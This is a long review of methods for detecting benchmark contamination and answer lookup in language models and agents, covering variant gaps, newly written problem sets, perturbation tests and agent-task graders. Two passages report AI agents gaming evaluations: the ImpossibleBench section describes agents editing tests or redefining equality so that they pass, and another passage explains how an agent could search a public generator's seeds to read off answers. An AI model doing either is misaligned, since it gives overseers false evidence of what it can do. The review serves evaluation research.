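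Llama 3 8B improved on new puzzles after training on puzzles whose answers were all wrong. It can't have improved by memorizing correct solutions, though most of the wrong answers still identified some of the people correctly. GPT-4o-mini improved when at most half the answers were wrong, but not when all of them were.

When Xie and colleagues reversed the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, accuracy fell almost to zero. They suggest that the models associate knights with honesty and so did not apply the new rule. A model could make this mistake on a puzzle it had never seen, so memorized puzzles may not explain the drop.

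These were small models by today's standards, and the researchers trained them repeatedly on the same puzzles. Still, the study shows that a model can have a large variant gap while it is learning to solve the tasks. Its accuracy on new tasks, rather than the gap, measures what it can do without lookup.

### Newly written problems

Testers can also write a new set of similar problems instead of changing the originals. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems with the same estimated number of steps and had to write a new one with that number.

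Zhang and colleagues started with 2,108 newly written problems and removed any that a second person answered differently or that failed a quality check. The remaining problems had slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, so the researchers discarded some to make the two distributions of answers as similar as possible.

They then tested whether the two sets were equally hard. Given four GSM8K problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes and averaged 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. The new problems therefore seem no harder for people, and may be slightly easier.

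Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, and found that they scored about the same on both sets. These models can't have memorized GSM8K, so comparing their scores is a good way to check whether the sets are equally difficult. But they solve so few of these problems that a moderate difference in difficulty would barely affect their scores.

The worst models scored about 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Scores fell at almost every model size in the Phi and Mistral families, but fell little or not at all for the leading models of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models' developers may have been more careful about contamination, or that these models may have been trained on GSM8K problems but reason well enough to solve new ones too. They favor the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without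 a drop, and its developer is unlikely to have protected only that model from contamination. The gap formula fits this explanation, since lookup adds little to the score of a model that can solve nearly all the problems without it.

A model whose score drops may still be able to reason. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems but solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

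To test whether memorization explained the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test problems. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it was trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36.

Some models were clear exceptions. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but assigned the GSM8K problems a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had hardly any drop, although their public training data include a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems, or chosen the version of a model that did best on GSM8K. Newly written problems can show that a benchmark score is too high, but it is difficult to tell whether lookup or one of these other causes is responsible.

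The comparison also has a sizable margin of error. If a model solves about 80% of the problems in both GSM1k and GSM8K's 1,319-problem test set, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A 3-point drop in one model could therefore be due to chance, although a similar drop in every model of a family is more convincing.

### Comparison with other models

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) criticizes the GSM1k study for lacking a statistical test and points out that slight differences between the two sets could explain part of the drops. It instead estimates the difference in difficulty from other models' scores. It uses "contamination" to mean an inflated score that doesn't carry over to similar tasks, whatever the cause, rather than the presence of test items in the training data.

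The method needs a second benchmark, which can consist of reworded questions, new questions of the same kind, or another benchmark for the same skill. A group of reference models takes both tests. If the model under suspicion would rank in the middle of this group on the second benchmark, its expected score on the original is the score of a model in the middle of the group there. A smooth curve fills in the values between the reference models. The estimated inflation is

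δ = actual score on the original − expected score on the original.

In Dekoninck and colleagues' example, a model scores 60% on the second benchmark. Reference models at that level would be expected to score 37% on the original, but this model scores 72%, so δ is 35 points. The raw gap is only 12 points because the second benchmark is much easier, a difficulty shift of −23 points. To test whether δ is significant, the researchers resample the questions and the reference models many times and recalculate it each time.

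They checked the method on 61 models that they had trained on half of a benchmark's questions, either in the original wording or reworded. They could measure the true inflation by comparing each model's scores on the two halves. With newly generated questions as the second benchmark, the method detected 98% of these models, and its estimates closely matched the true inflation.

Reworded questions were a less reliable test. On GSM8K, the test missed models that had trained on reworded questions when the second benchmark also consisted of reworded questions. Their training helped them on both benchmarks, whereas the test assumes that memorized answers help only on the original questions. The test also missed models that had seen the training questions only once.

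Dekoninck and colleagues applied the method to public models using newly generated questions, and estimated that Mistral 7B's score of 39% on GSM8K was 8 points too high. The estimates are relative to the reference models, so if those models' scores are inflated too, the method detects only the additional inflation in the tested model's score. The researchers reduce this problem by testing each reference model against the others and removing suspicious ones.

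The method also assumes that a change in the questions affects the model under test as much as it affects reference models of similar ability. This assumption seems to have failed for Phi-2, which scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than expected from its results on MathQA, another mathematics benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the answer format is responsible. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, which Phi-2 learned to do well, while MathQA's multiple-choice questions require an immediate answer. The difference was highly statistically significant, but it is weak evidence of lookup because the format could explain it.

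### The same change on unpublished problems

Applying the same change to problems that the model can't have seen is a more direct way to estimate the difficulty shift. Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024), in *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, show why this is necessary even for simple addition. They wrote 1,000 pairs of numbers and put each pair into seven wordings, such as "Find the sum of 56 and 723" and "Perform an addition operation on the numerical values 35 and 85."

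Before any extra training, Llama 2 7B found "Find the sum" the easiest wording and "Perform an addition operation" the hardest. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues then trained the model on 700 of the number pairs, each in one wording, and tested it on all the pairs in all seven wordings. For numbers of several lengths, the model did better on new pairs in some wordings than on pairs it had trained on in others, so wording can matter more than whether the model has seen the numbers. A fall in score caused by harder wording can therefore be mistaken for a sign of contamination, and easier wording can hide contamination by keeping the score up.

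Subtracting one gap from the other corrects for this. In an invented example, testers use the same rules to change the numbers in a set of published problems and in a set they have kept private.

| Problems | Original version | Variant | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published | 84% | 76% | 8 points |
| Unpublished | 85% | 81% | 4 points |

The model can't have looked up answers to the unpublished problems, so their 4-point gap estimates the difficulty shift. Subtracting it from the published problems' gap leaves 4 points due to lookup. Without lookup, the model would have solved 80% of the published originals. If it looked up answers to easy and hard problems equally often, the fraction *m* that it looked up satisfies *m*(1 − 0.8) = 4%, so *m* is 20%.

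The unpublished problems don't have to be exactly as hard as the published ones. In this example they are easier, and comparing only the scores on the original versions, 84% against 85%, would have suggested that there was no lookup. But the test only works if, without lookup, the change would lower both scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful when one set is much easier than the other. For instance, if the model solves nearly all the problems in one set, harder numbers may barely affect its score there. The best unpublished problems therefore closely match the published set, like those in GSM1k.

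The problems also have to stay unpublished. To test commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had to send their problems to the companies that run the models. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on the problems, but kept a few back in case they did.

This control measures only how much a model gains from recalling particular problems. A model that has trained on thousands of similar problems or stored a general procedure benefits on published and unpublished problems alike, so subtracting one score from the other cancels that benefit.

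The main drawback is that the estimate requires many problems, because it combines the errors of four scores. With 500 problems in each set and independent results, the 4 points in the example would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. Each set would need about 1,500 problems for the 4 points to be statistically significant. Comparing each problem with its own variant reduces the error, but the size of the reduction depends on the data.

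Huang and colleagues' comparison of MATH's training and test problems allows a similar subtraction. For Llama 3.1 8B, it leaves 12 points attributable to familiarity with the training problems, but the comparison used only 164 training problems and 115 test problems. If the results were independent, the standard error would be about 8 points, so a 12-point difference could be chance.

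## Lookup that scores miss, and more direct signs of it

A model that scores as well on variants as on the originals may still have trained on rewritten versions of the test, applied a stored procedure that fits every variant, or found the program that generates them. Whether its success counts as lookup depends on where its answers came from.

A model that trained on the renumbered phone call problem and repeats 26 from memory has looked up the answer, just as it would have by repeating 31 for the original. If it instead trained on hundreds of phone call problems with other prices, it may have stored only the two-price procedure. Running that procedure without checking it also counts as lookup.

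An agent that finds the generator can skip the task, because a generator usually computes the answer along with the question. With a public generator such as Reasoning Gym, the agent can try seeds until the output matches its question, then read off the answer. This is lookup even if the search is clever, because the agent doesn't work out the answer from the task it was given. At 10,000 instances a second, trying all 4.3 billion seeds in a 32-bit range takes about five days, but the first 10,000 take one second. Testers can prevent this by choosing a long secret seed and running the generator where the agent can't read it.

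### Training on rewritten test items

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DVD*, studied variant contamination, or training on rewritten versions of test items. To produce contaminated models, they had GPT-4o rewrite questions from Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad mathematics, and SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level subjects. GPT-4o replaced names and objects, moved the problem to a new setting, changed the numbers, or rearranged the text. In one problem, 16 students in a competition became a group of sixteen participants in a contest. GPT-4o also filtered out rewrites that lost information or had poor solutions.

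The researchers then fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B on the rewritten problems. They report that accuracy on the original benchmarks rose significantly, although the training data contained no exact copies.

The four kinds of rewriting differ in what they let a model look up. When only the names or the setting change, the answer stays the same and the model can recall it. When the numbers change, the model has seen the method but usually not the answer to the original. Liang and colleagues count both as contamination, but seeing a version with different numbers is closer to practice on similar problems.

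They used AUC to measure how well eight detectors could tell contaminated questions from clean ones. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen contaminated question a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the range of results for five detectors on the four Qwen models, each fine-tuned in two ways.

| Detector | What it measures | Omni-MATH | SuperGPQA |
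| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | How unexpected the model finds the original answer | 0.54–0.57 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Min-K%++ | How unexpected it finds the least likely words, after calibration | 0.61–0.69 | 0.36–0.46 |
| CDD | How little its answers differ in wording | 0.49–0.51 | 0.50–0.60 |
| Embedding similarity | How similar its answers are in meaning | 0.51–0.61 | 0.52–0.71 |
| DVD | How much its uncertainty varies between answers | 0.67–0.77 | 0.67–0.77 |

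On SuperGPQA, Min-K%++ did worse than guessing because it tended to rate clean questions as more suspicious than contaminated ones. DVD, the researchers' own method, was the best of the eight methods in 15 of the 16 comparisons.

DVD samples 50 responses to a question, with some randomness. In each response, it finds the 20 tokens that the model considered least likely, adds up the logarithms of their probabilities, and divides the sum by the length of the response. The DVD score is the variance of these 50 values. Liang and colleagues think that a model facing a contaminated question sometimes follows a memorized solution and sometimes improvises, while a model facing a clean question always improvises. If it follows memory in a share π of its responses, and the values have means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂² in the two states, the total variance is

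πσ₁² + (1 − π)σ₂² + π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₂)².

The last term comes from switching between the states. For example, if both variances are 0.01, the means are −0.2 and −0.6, and the model follows memory half the time, the total variance is 0.05, five times the variance in either state alone. But if the model follows memory every time, the last term is zero. By this reasoning, DVD could miss the most thoroughly memorized questions.

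With an AUC of 0.67 to 0.77, DVD also puts between 23% and 33% of pairs in the wrong order, too many for a verdict on a single question. The AUC also depends on the choice of 20 tokens. In one test, it stayed above 0.74 for 18 to 26 tokens but fell to about 0.58 at the ends of the tested range, worse than Min-K%++ on the same model. Liang and colleagues warn that the length and format of responses affect the score, and that contamination in real training data may look different from rewrites by GPT-4o.

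### Rewriting a whole benchmark

If a benchmark has leaked, its owners may hope to save it by rewriting the questions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of doing this. They argue that a good rewrite needs two properties, which they measure question by question:

- Fidelity is the share of questions on which an uncontaminated model gets the same result, right or wrong, in the original and rewritten versions.
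- Contamination resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which a model gets the same result before and after training on the originals.

A model can get the same total score on the originals and the rewrites even when fidelity, the share of questions with the same result in both versions, is low. If it solves only questions 1 and 2 of five originals and only questions 4 and 5 of their rewrites, it scores 40% both times, but the result is the same only on question 3, so fidelity is 20%.

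Sun and colleagues began with 14 models and kept the 10 that passed three contamination checks on all five benchmarks. They then deliberately contaminated these models in two ways. For mild contamination, they trained for one pass on the benchmark mixed with 20,000 other examples, and for intensive contamination, they trained for three passes on the benchmark alone. The table shows average results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after intensive contamination.

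| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.927 | 0.854 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Six changes combined | 0.686 | 0.889 |
| New question about how the concepts relate | 0.666 | 0.964 |

Light edits barely improved resistance, and heavier ones reduced fidelity. None of the 16 strategies meant to preserve the questions' meaning improved resistance significantly over the unchanged questions on every benchmark. The other four strategies had a language model write new questions on the same subject. These improved resistance significantly on both benchmarks where Sun and colleagues tried them, but their fidelity was only 0.66 to 0.77. Sun and colleagues conclude that no existing strategy achieves both resistance and fidelity.

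Their examples show how rewriting changes a task. One question asked for the products of a reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide, which takes only simple recall, but the rewrite asked how this reaction compares with other neutralization reactions. Another rewrite added "in the United States" to a question about the voting age, which made the original answer wrong.

On RepliQA, which asks about invented people and places, translation into Chinese raised resistance from 0.597 to 0.959, with a fidelity of 0.962. Every strategy had a fidelity of at least 0.957 on this benchmark, probably because uncontaminated models fail most of its questions in any version. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the general verdict than it seems.

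The verdict doesn't cover templates like those of GSM-Symbolic, because none of the 20 strategies simply gives a problem new numbers and computes the new answer. On GSM8K, Sun and colleagues tried only added context, rewording, misspelling and translation, and resistance after intensive contamination never rose above 0.771, compared with 0.737 for the unchanged problems. Resistance can also be low without lookup, because a model that learns something useful from training on the original questions will solve more of the rewritten ones.

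### Scores that survive missing words

Another kind of test removes information that an honest solver needs, so that a stable score is the suspicious result. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted whole classes of words from MNLI, a set of sentence pairs. The system must say whether the first sentence, the premise, implies the second, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. They measured the share of above-chance performance that a system kept:

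*R* = 100 × (accuracy after the change − chance)/(accuracy before − chance)

With three answers, chance is 33.3%, so a system that falls from 90% to 61.7% has an *R* of 50. When the nouns were removed, the systems that answered directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a similar benchmark whose hypotheses were written to fool strong models. Word order also mattered less on MNLI than on ANLI.

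Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found little support for the idea that models recognize MNLI items even without the nouns, although MNLI is old and widely copied. They searched the public training data of an earlier version of OLMo, one of the model families they tested, and found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round but only 21% of MNLI's. They also ran 80 comparisons between items with and without such matches. Seven showed a statistically significant difference, when about 4 would be expected by chance, and the differences went in both directions.

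The better explanation is that many MNLI hypotheses contain clues to the answer. For example, writers often made a contradiction by adding "not" or "never". A simple classifier given only the hypotheses got 54.3% right. When the researchers removed the nouns, the three models that were most robust to missing words on MNLI lost less accuracy on the items this classifier solved than on the other items. They lost more on the solved items when the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removed "not" and "never".

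The researchers made 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which no model could have seen. With nouns removed, all eight language models kept more of their performance on items in MNLI's style (50% to 75%) than on items written without MNLI's giveaways (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, all seven models tested this way kept more of their performance on the items without giveaways. Memorized answers can't explain this pattern, but the two sets of items also differ in other ways, such as the length of the hypotheses, and only one volunteer checked the label for most items.

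On 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with evidence passages, models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance when all the evidence was removed. The questions alone didn't give away the answers, and the researchers found no sign that the models had memorized the items, so they think the models knew the biology. Recalling a fact instead of deriving it from the passage is lookup without contamination if the test is meant to measure reading, but it is the intended skill if the test is meant to measure knowledge.

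Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that robustness alone doesn't prove either understanding or memorization. The models scored 93% to 98% on the new items without giveaways when the text was complete, so they could evidently draw the inferences, even though much of MNLI doesn't require them to.

### Counting old answers

A system's wrong answers can be more informative than the size of its score drop. The old-answer rate is the share of answer-changing variants on which a system gives the original task's answer.

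Suppose ordinary errors produce the old answer on 2% of variants, but a model gives the old answer on 15 of 100. If the errors are independent, the probability that they would produce 15 or more old answers is about one in 600 million, so most of these answers must have another cause, most likely recall. The estimated share of variants on which the model recalled the old answer is (0.15 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.02), or about 13%.

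This estimate depends on the 2%, which testers have to measure. They can make the same changes to unpublished problems and count how often the model gives the original answer to a changed problem, even though it has never seen the original. The rate can be much higher than 2%. On a test with four options, a model that gets 30% of the variants wrong and picks evenly among the wrong options gives the old answer 10% of the time without any memory of the originals.

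Some edits also make the old answer a natural mistake. If an edit to the phone call problem drops the price to 30 cents a minute after 25 minutes, the correct cost falls from 31 dollars to 24. A solver who overlooks the new clause will get 31 without having memorized it. If all the numbers change instead, a solver is unlikely to reach 31 by accident, so that answer is clearer evidence of memorization.

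As with *MemoReason*, a low old-answer rate doesn't rule out lookup on the originals. A model may also reuse an old method, as some did on the hard perturbations in MATH-Perturb, and get a wrong answer that differs from the original one.

### Familiar puzzles with new answers

Classic puzzles suit this kind of test because their answers appear in many places. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles with different answers, often by making the puzzle trivial. They call it "phantom recall" when a model confidently applies a memorized solution to a puzzle that the solution no longer fits.

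In one of the originals, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random and start walking along the edges. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in 2 of 8 cases, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, "all the ants randomly pick the clockwise direction." They can't collide, so the answer is 0, but models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4.

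Models solved nearly all the original puzzles but did much worse on the altered ones. OpenAI's o3 solved 59.7% of the altered puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. These models are now old. Extra difficulty probably doesn't explain the drop, since many of the altered puzzles require less reasoning than the originals.

The altered puzzles can be strange, though. Picking a direction at random makes no sense when there is only one, and one of the three models wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". It may have recalled the old answer, or it may have corrected an apparent typo and solved the corrected puzzle. Another puzzle asks how a dog crossed a river without a bridge and without getting its fur wet, and the expected answer is that the dog is bald. That the river was frozen is not an unreasonable answer, even though the puzzle mentions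 a hot day.

Accuracy on these puzzles therefore does not measure recall. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues consider phantom recall one of the main causes of error, but their detailed categories cover faults in the reasoning, such as insufficient evidence or an unsupported assumption, rather than whether the final answer matches the original puzzle's. Testers who want to know how often models give the original answer have to record those matches separately.

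Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prompted models to read the puzzle twice, use no memorized solutions and check the answer against the question. Accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 points in five open models. The models were therefore able to solve some puzzles they had failed without the prompt, although the longer prompt may have helped for reasons unrelated to memory.

### Paraphrases and altered numbers together

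Testing a model on both a paraphrase and an answer-changing edit of the same problem is more informative than using either alone, because only a model that works out its answers should get both right.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* used this pair of tests on MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems in 11 languages. Its three models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, could sometimes answer without writing out any reasoning. They might have calculated the answer internally or remembered it. To distinguish the two, the study took the problems that a model had solved this way at least once in ten attempts and made two variants of each, one with a single number changed and one reworded without changing the answer. The table gives the English results in percent, again based on ten attempts per problem.

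| Model | Old answer after edit: no written reasoning, with reasoning | Correct after paraphrase: no written reasoning, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion parameters | 31, 25 | 70, 100 |
| 14 billion parameters | 27, 16 | 86, 100 |
| 32 billion parameters | 32, 20 | 81, 99 |

The researchers conclude that the models memorized some answers but mostly recomputed them. The figures of around 30% overstate memorization. About 10% of the edits left the correct answer unchanged, so a model could match the old answer by being right. Allowing ten attempts per problem also raises the figures. If a model gives the old answer in 2% of attempts, independently each time, it does so at least once in ten attempts on 18% of problems.

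Allowing for both effects, the largest model's 32% could mean that it gives an old answer in only about 3% of single attempts. Ordinary guessing might produce that many, especially when the model writes no reasoning and the answers are small whole numbers. The selection of problems also raises the rate, because problems that a model can answer immediately are the most likely to be in its memory. The low share of old answers is therefore stronger evidence against widespread recall than it appears from the headline figures.

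### Answers that identify their source

The old-answer rate is hard to interpret when a solver could reach the old answer by mistake. Computer security contests have a way around this. In a capture-the-flag contest, teams break into specially prepared programs that each hide a piece of text called a flag, and submit the flags for points. Usually, every team gets the same problem and flag, so one team can copy the flag from another.

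In *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions*, Burket, Chapman and colleagues (2015) used a generator to give teams different versions of a problem with different flags. A team that submits the flag from another team's version has almost certainly copied it. For example, a random flag of 16 hexadecimal digits has about 18 billion billion possible values, so a team is extremely unlikely to hit another team's flag by chance.

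About 0.8% of the flags submitted for these problems were copied, and 14% of the teams submitted at least one copied flag. In 68% of the cases, the team later solved the problem on its own, so copying was poor evidence that a team lacked the skill. Similarly, lookup can add less to a model's score than the number of answers it looked up, because the model might have solved some of those problems without it.

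This method catches teams that copy a flag, but not teams that borrow another team's method to find their own flag. The generator can make such borrowing harder by varying the problem as well as the flag. According to the documentation of picoCTF, a platform for these contests, a template can change the size of a memory buffer so that an attack written for one version fails on another. The documentation also warns that teams may sometimes have legitimate reasons for sharing flags.

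Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* from programming tasks in two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. They altered the tests to contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. For example, the specification might ask for a function that adds two numbers, while the test expects 2 plus 2 to be 5. An agent that follows the specification fails the test, so the share of these tasks that an agent passes is its cheating rate.

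The violations range from editing the tests to redefining the equality operator so that a comparison is true whatever the program returns. Only some of them are lookup. An agent that copies the expected value from the test file into its program has retrieved the answer, but one that deletes the test has avoided the task without finding an answer. Zhong and colleagues also found that the prompt, access to the tests and feedback affect the cheating rate, so the rate applies to an agent in a particular setup. It doesn't measure how often the same agent would cheat on a task it could solve honestly.

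### Tests on deliberately contaminated models

To find out how often a contamination test is wrong, researchers need models whose training they know. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, made such models by fine-tuning LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, which accept both images and text, on a benchmark's test questions about images. They used two training methods for each model and saved a copy after one, two and three passes through the data, which gave them 12 contaminated models to compare with the two clean ones.

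Their variants keep the question but change the picture so that a different answer becomes correct. In one example, the speed limit on a road sign changes from 35 to 45. GPT-4o describes the new scene, and an image generator draws it while preserving the outlines of the original. People then removed every picture that didn't allow one clear answer, which left 495 of the 1,500 questions in MMStar, one of the two benchmarks.

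Park and colleagues call a model contaminated if it scores lower on the variants than on the originals. The table shows MMStar scores in percent for the clean models and one of the two training methods.

| Model | Originals | Variants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA, clean | 37.8 | 69.3 |
| LLaVA, one pass | 52.5 | 44.2 |
| LLaVA, three passes | 54.3 | 38.2 |
| Qwen, clean | 62.0 | 78.2 |
| Qwen, one pass | 78.4 | 71.3 |
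| Qwen, three passes | 96.0 | 63.6 |

All 12 contaminated models scored lower on the variants and both clean models scored higher, so the test produced no misses or false alarms. An older test replaces the wrong options with answers to unrelated questions, which makes the questions easier. Only 4 of the 12 contaminated models scored lower on this version, so if a lower score is the sign of contamination, the older test missed the other 8.

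The sample is too small to establish low error rates. Even if the 12 contaminated models were independent, a test that missed none of them could still miss up to 22% of such models, at 95% confidence. The models aren't independent, because the copies come from the same few training runs. With only two clean models, the results hardly limit the false alarm rate.

The variants were also much easier for the clean models, which scored higher on them by 31.5 points for LLaVA and 16.2 for Qwen. In one example from Park and colleagues, the image generator had made a small, barely legible sign large and clear. Easier variants keep clean models from being falsely flagged, but they can also hide mild contamination.

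Contaminated models did worse on the variants than they had before contamination. LLaVA's accuracy, for example, fell from 69.3% to 38.2% after three training passes. It may have repeated the old answers when it recognized the questions, or the training may have damaged its ability to read pictures. How often it chose the old answer could help distinguish these explanations, because damage alone would spread the errors over all the wrong options.

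The test can also miss contamination when a new picture looks too different from the old one, because a model that memorized the original may still solve the variant from the picture itself. Park and colleagues found that 17 of the 495 MMStar pictures had changed this much.

Weaker contamination left much smaller signs. When LLaVA trained for one pass on paraphrased MMStar questions, one of the two training methods produced a drop of only 6 questions out of 495. When the second benchmark, RealWorldQA, was mixed into a training set of 665,000 examples, LLaVA scored 51.8% on the originals and 50.0% on the variants, a difference of 8 questions out of 440. The rule flagged both models, but differences this small could easily be chance. The second model's score on the originals was also no higher than the clean model's 52.1%, so the leaked questions had not inflated it.

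## Variants of coding, data-science and discovery tasks for agents

A task for an agent may take hundreds of steps and end in a repaired program, a trained model or a scientific finding, whereas most of the tasks discussed so far end in a number, a choice or a short text. Anyone who makes a variant of an agent's task has to change several things together: the instructions, the files or simulated system the agent works in, the reference solution, and the grader, the program that decides whether the result is correct.

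Suppose an agent has to repair a faulty function that reads dates. The task's makers could rename the function so that a patch recalled from the original project no longer fits. They would then have to update the hidden tests and every file that calls the function. If one test still uses the old name, every correct repair fails. Renaming is also a weak defense against recall, because an agent that remembers the patch can adapt it to the new name. Changing the code around a flaw in a security exercise, but not the flaw itself, is weak for the same reason.

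The makers of a data-analysis task can change its data, for example by removing a few rows from a table. This changes the table's averages, so an agent that repeats a published average or downloads the original table gets a slightly wrong result. The grader then needs new reference values and a tolerance small enough to reject the old ones. Removing five rows out of 10,000 may change an average so little that the old answer still passes.

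### Faulty graders and broken tasks

Graders for agent tasks can be unreliable even before anyone varies the tasks. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 attempts scored as failures by five benchmarks for agents that operate websites and desktop programs. They found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of cases the agent had done the task but the grader rejected the result, and in 4.7% the task was broken. One broken task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

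Wrong verdicts ranged from 0 of 24 on one benchmark to 5 of 23 on another, though these samples are small. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it can't show how often graders accept wrong results.

Such faults distort the variant gap if they are more common in the variants than in the originals. Suppose an agent can solve 80% of the tasks in either version, but 5% of the variants are broken. It then scores 76% on the variants, a gap of 4 points without any lookup.

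A new grader can run without errors and still be faulty. *MLExpert* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents turn past contests from Kaggle, a data-science competition website, into new tasks. The agents write code that prepares the data and scores the results, and the system runs the scoring code to confirm that it returns a valid score. Human reviewers then dropped six of the 160 resulting tasks because of problems with the labels or the scoring. A stronger automatic check would confirm that the new reference solution passes and, if the variant is meant to change the answer, that the original solution fails.

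### Rewritten competition descriptions

*MLE-bench* (2024) is a benchmark of 75 Kaggle competitions. The agent gets a description and a dataset, has up to 24 hours to train a model, and wins a medal if its predictions score well enough compared with those of the human competitors. Winners often explain their methods on Kaggle, so a language model may have learned them in training.

To test for this, the researchers rewrote all 75 descriptions by hand, removing the competitions' names, all references to Kaggle, and any text that an agent didn't strictly need. They ran GPT-4o ten times on the rewritten set using AIDE, a program that keeps prompting the model to improve its solution. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of the rewritten competitions and 8.5% of the originals, with standard errors of 1.0 and 0.6 percentage points.

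The difference between these rates has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the result is compatible with a true drop of up to 2.4 points, or fewer than two of the 75 competitions. This rules out a large effect on the score. But GPT-4o won medals in only six or seven competitions on average, so a drop of 2.4 points would mean losing more than a quarter of its medals.

The new descriptions also left other clues, such as the column names in the data, from which an agent might recognize a competition. In early experiments, GPT-4's base model could reproduce several rows of Kaggle's well-known Titanic passenger dataset when given the first few.

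The more important limitation is that this check can't expose a memorized procedure, just as changing the numbers in a word problem can't. If a model has learned from winners' posts that averaging several models' predictions helps, it can do so just as well when the competition isn't named. The researchers acknowledge that it is difficult to detect when a model reuses high-level strategies like this. An agent that first tests such a strategy on held-out data is doing more than recalling it.

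The researchers also tested whether GPT-4o did better on competitions it was more familiar with. They measured familiarity as the average probability that GPT-4o's base model assigned to the text of each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, and found no correlation with GPT-4o's performance. They make no claims about later models.

A newer check compares code instead of rewriting tasks. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares an agent's programs for 30 competitions with 1,350 real solutions. It uses the similarity between pairs of those real solutions as a baseline, because people who enter the same competition and use the same software library will write similar code anyway. The researchers conclude that the agent was solving the problems rather than recalling answers. But comparing code can't reveal a borrowed strategy the agent implemented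 in its own way.

### New tasks with disguised tools

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) generates both its tasks and their answers by program. An agent has to complete five system-administration tasks in a row on a simulated computer, using 28 tools for jobs such as reading files and testing network connections. The tasks come from 20 templates. In one, the agent must find the connection log for a certain port, identify the database process involved, and look up an internal hostname. The program fills in new details for each episode, and the simulator computes the correct answer from the state it has just created, so the grader needs no manual changes.

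The benchmark also disguises the tools. For example, a tool for reading files gets a random code as its name, and its inputs and outputs get equally uninformative labels. The agent has to try each tool to find out what it does. In a harder version, some tool names also change between tasks. The hardest version adds random failures and time limits. The table shows the percentage of 20 episodes in which a model completed all five tasks.

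| Model | Ordinary names | Disguised | Disguised and changing | Hardest version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 90 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60 | 35 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of 15 models | 93 | 32 | 23 | 3 |

Toh and colleagues conclude convincingly that most models depend heavily on the meanings of tool names, but this doesn't mean that the models had memorized solutions. A tool's name is part of the information in the task, and removing it creates extra work for any solver. With ordinary names, most models needed 25 to 28 actions for the five tasks. Finding out what all the disguised tools do takes at least 47 calls, because nine tools need one call each and the other 19 need two, the first to find out which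 inputs the tool takes. Models that completed the disguised episodes averaged 81 to 130 actions.

Some of the drop comes from ending episodes early. All of GPT-5.4's failures with disguised tools occurred because it stopped while it still had actions left.

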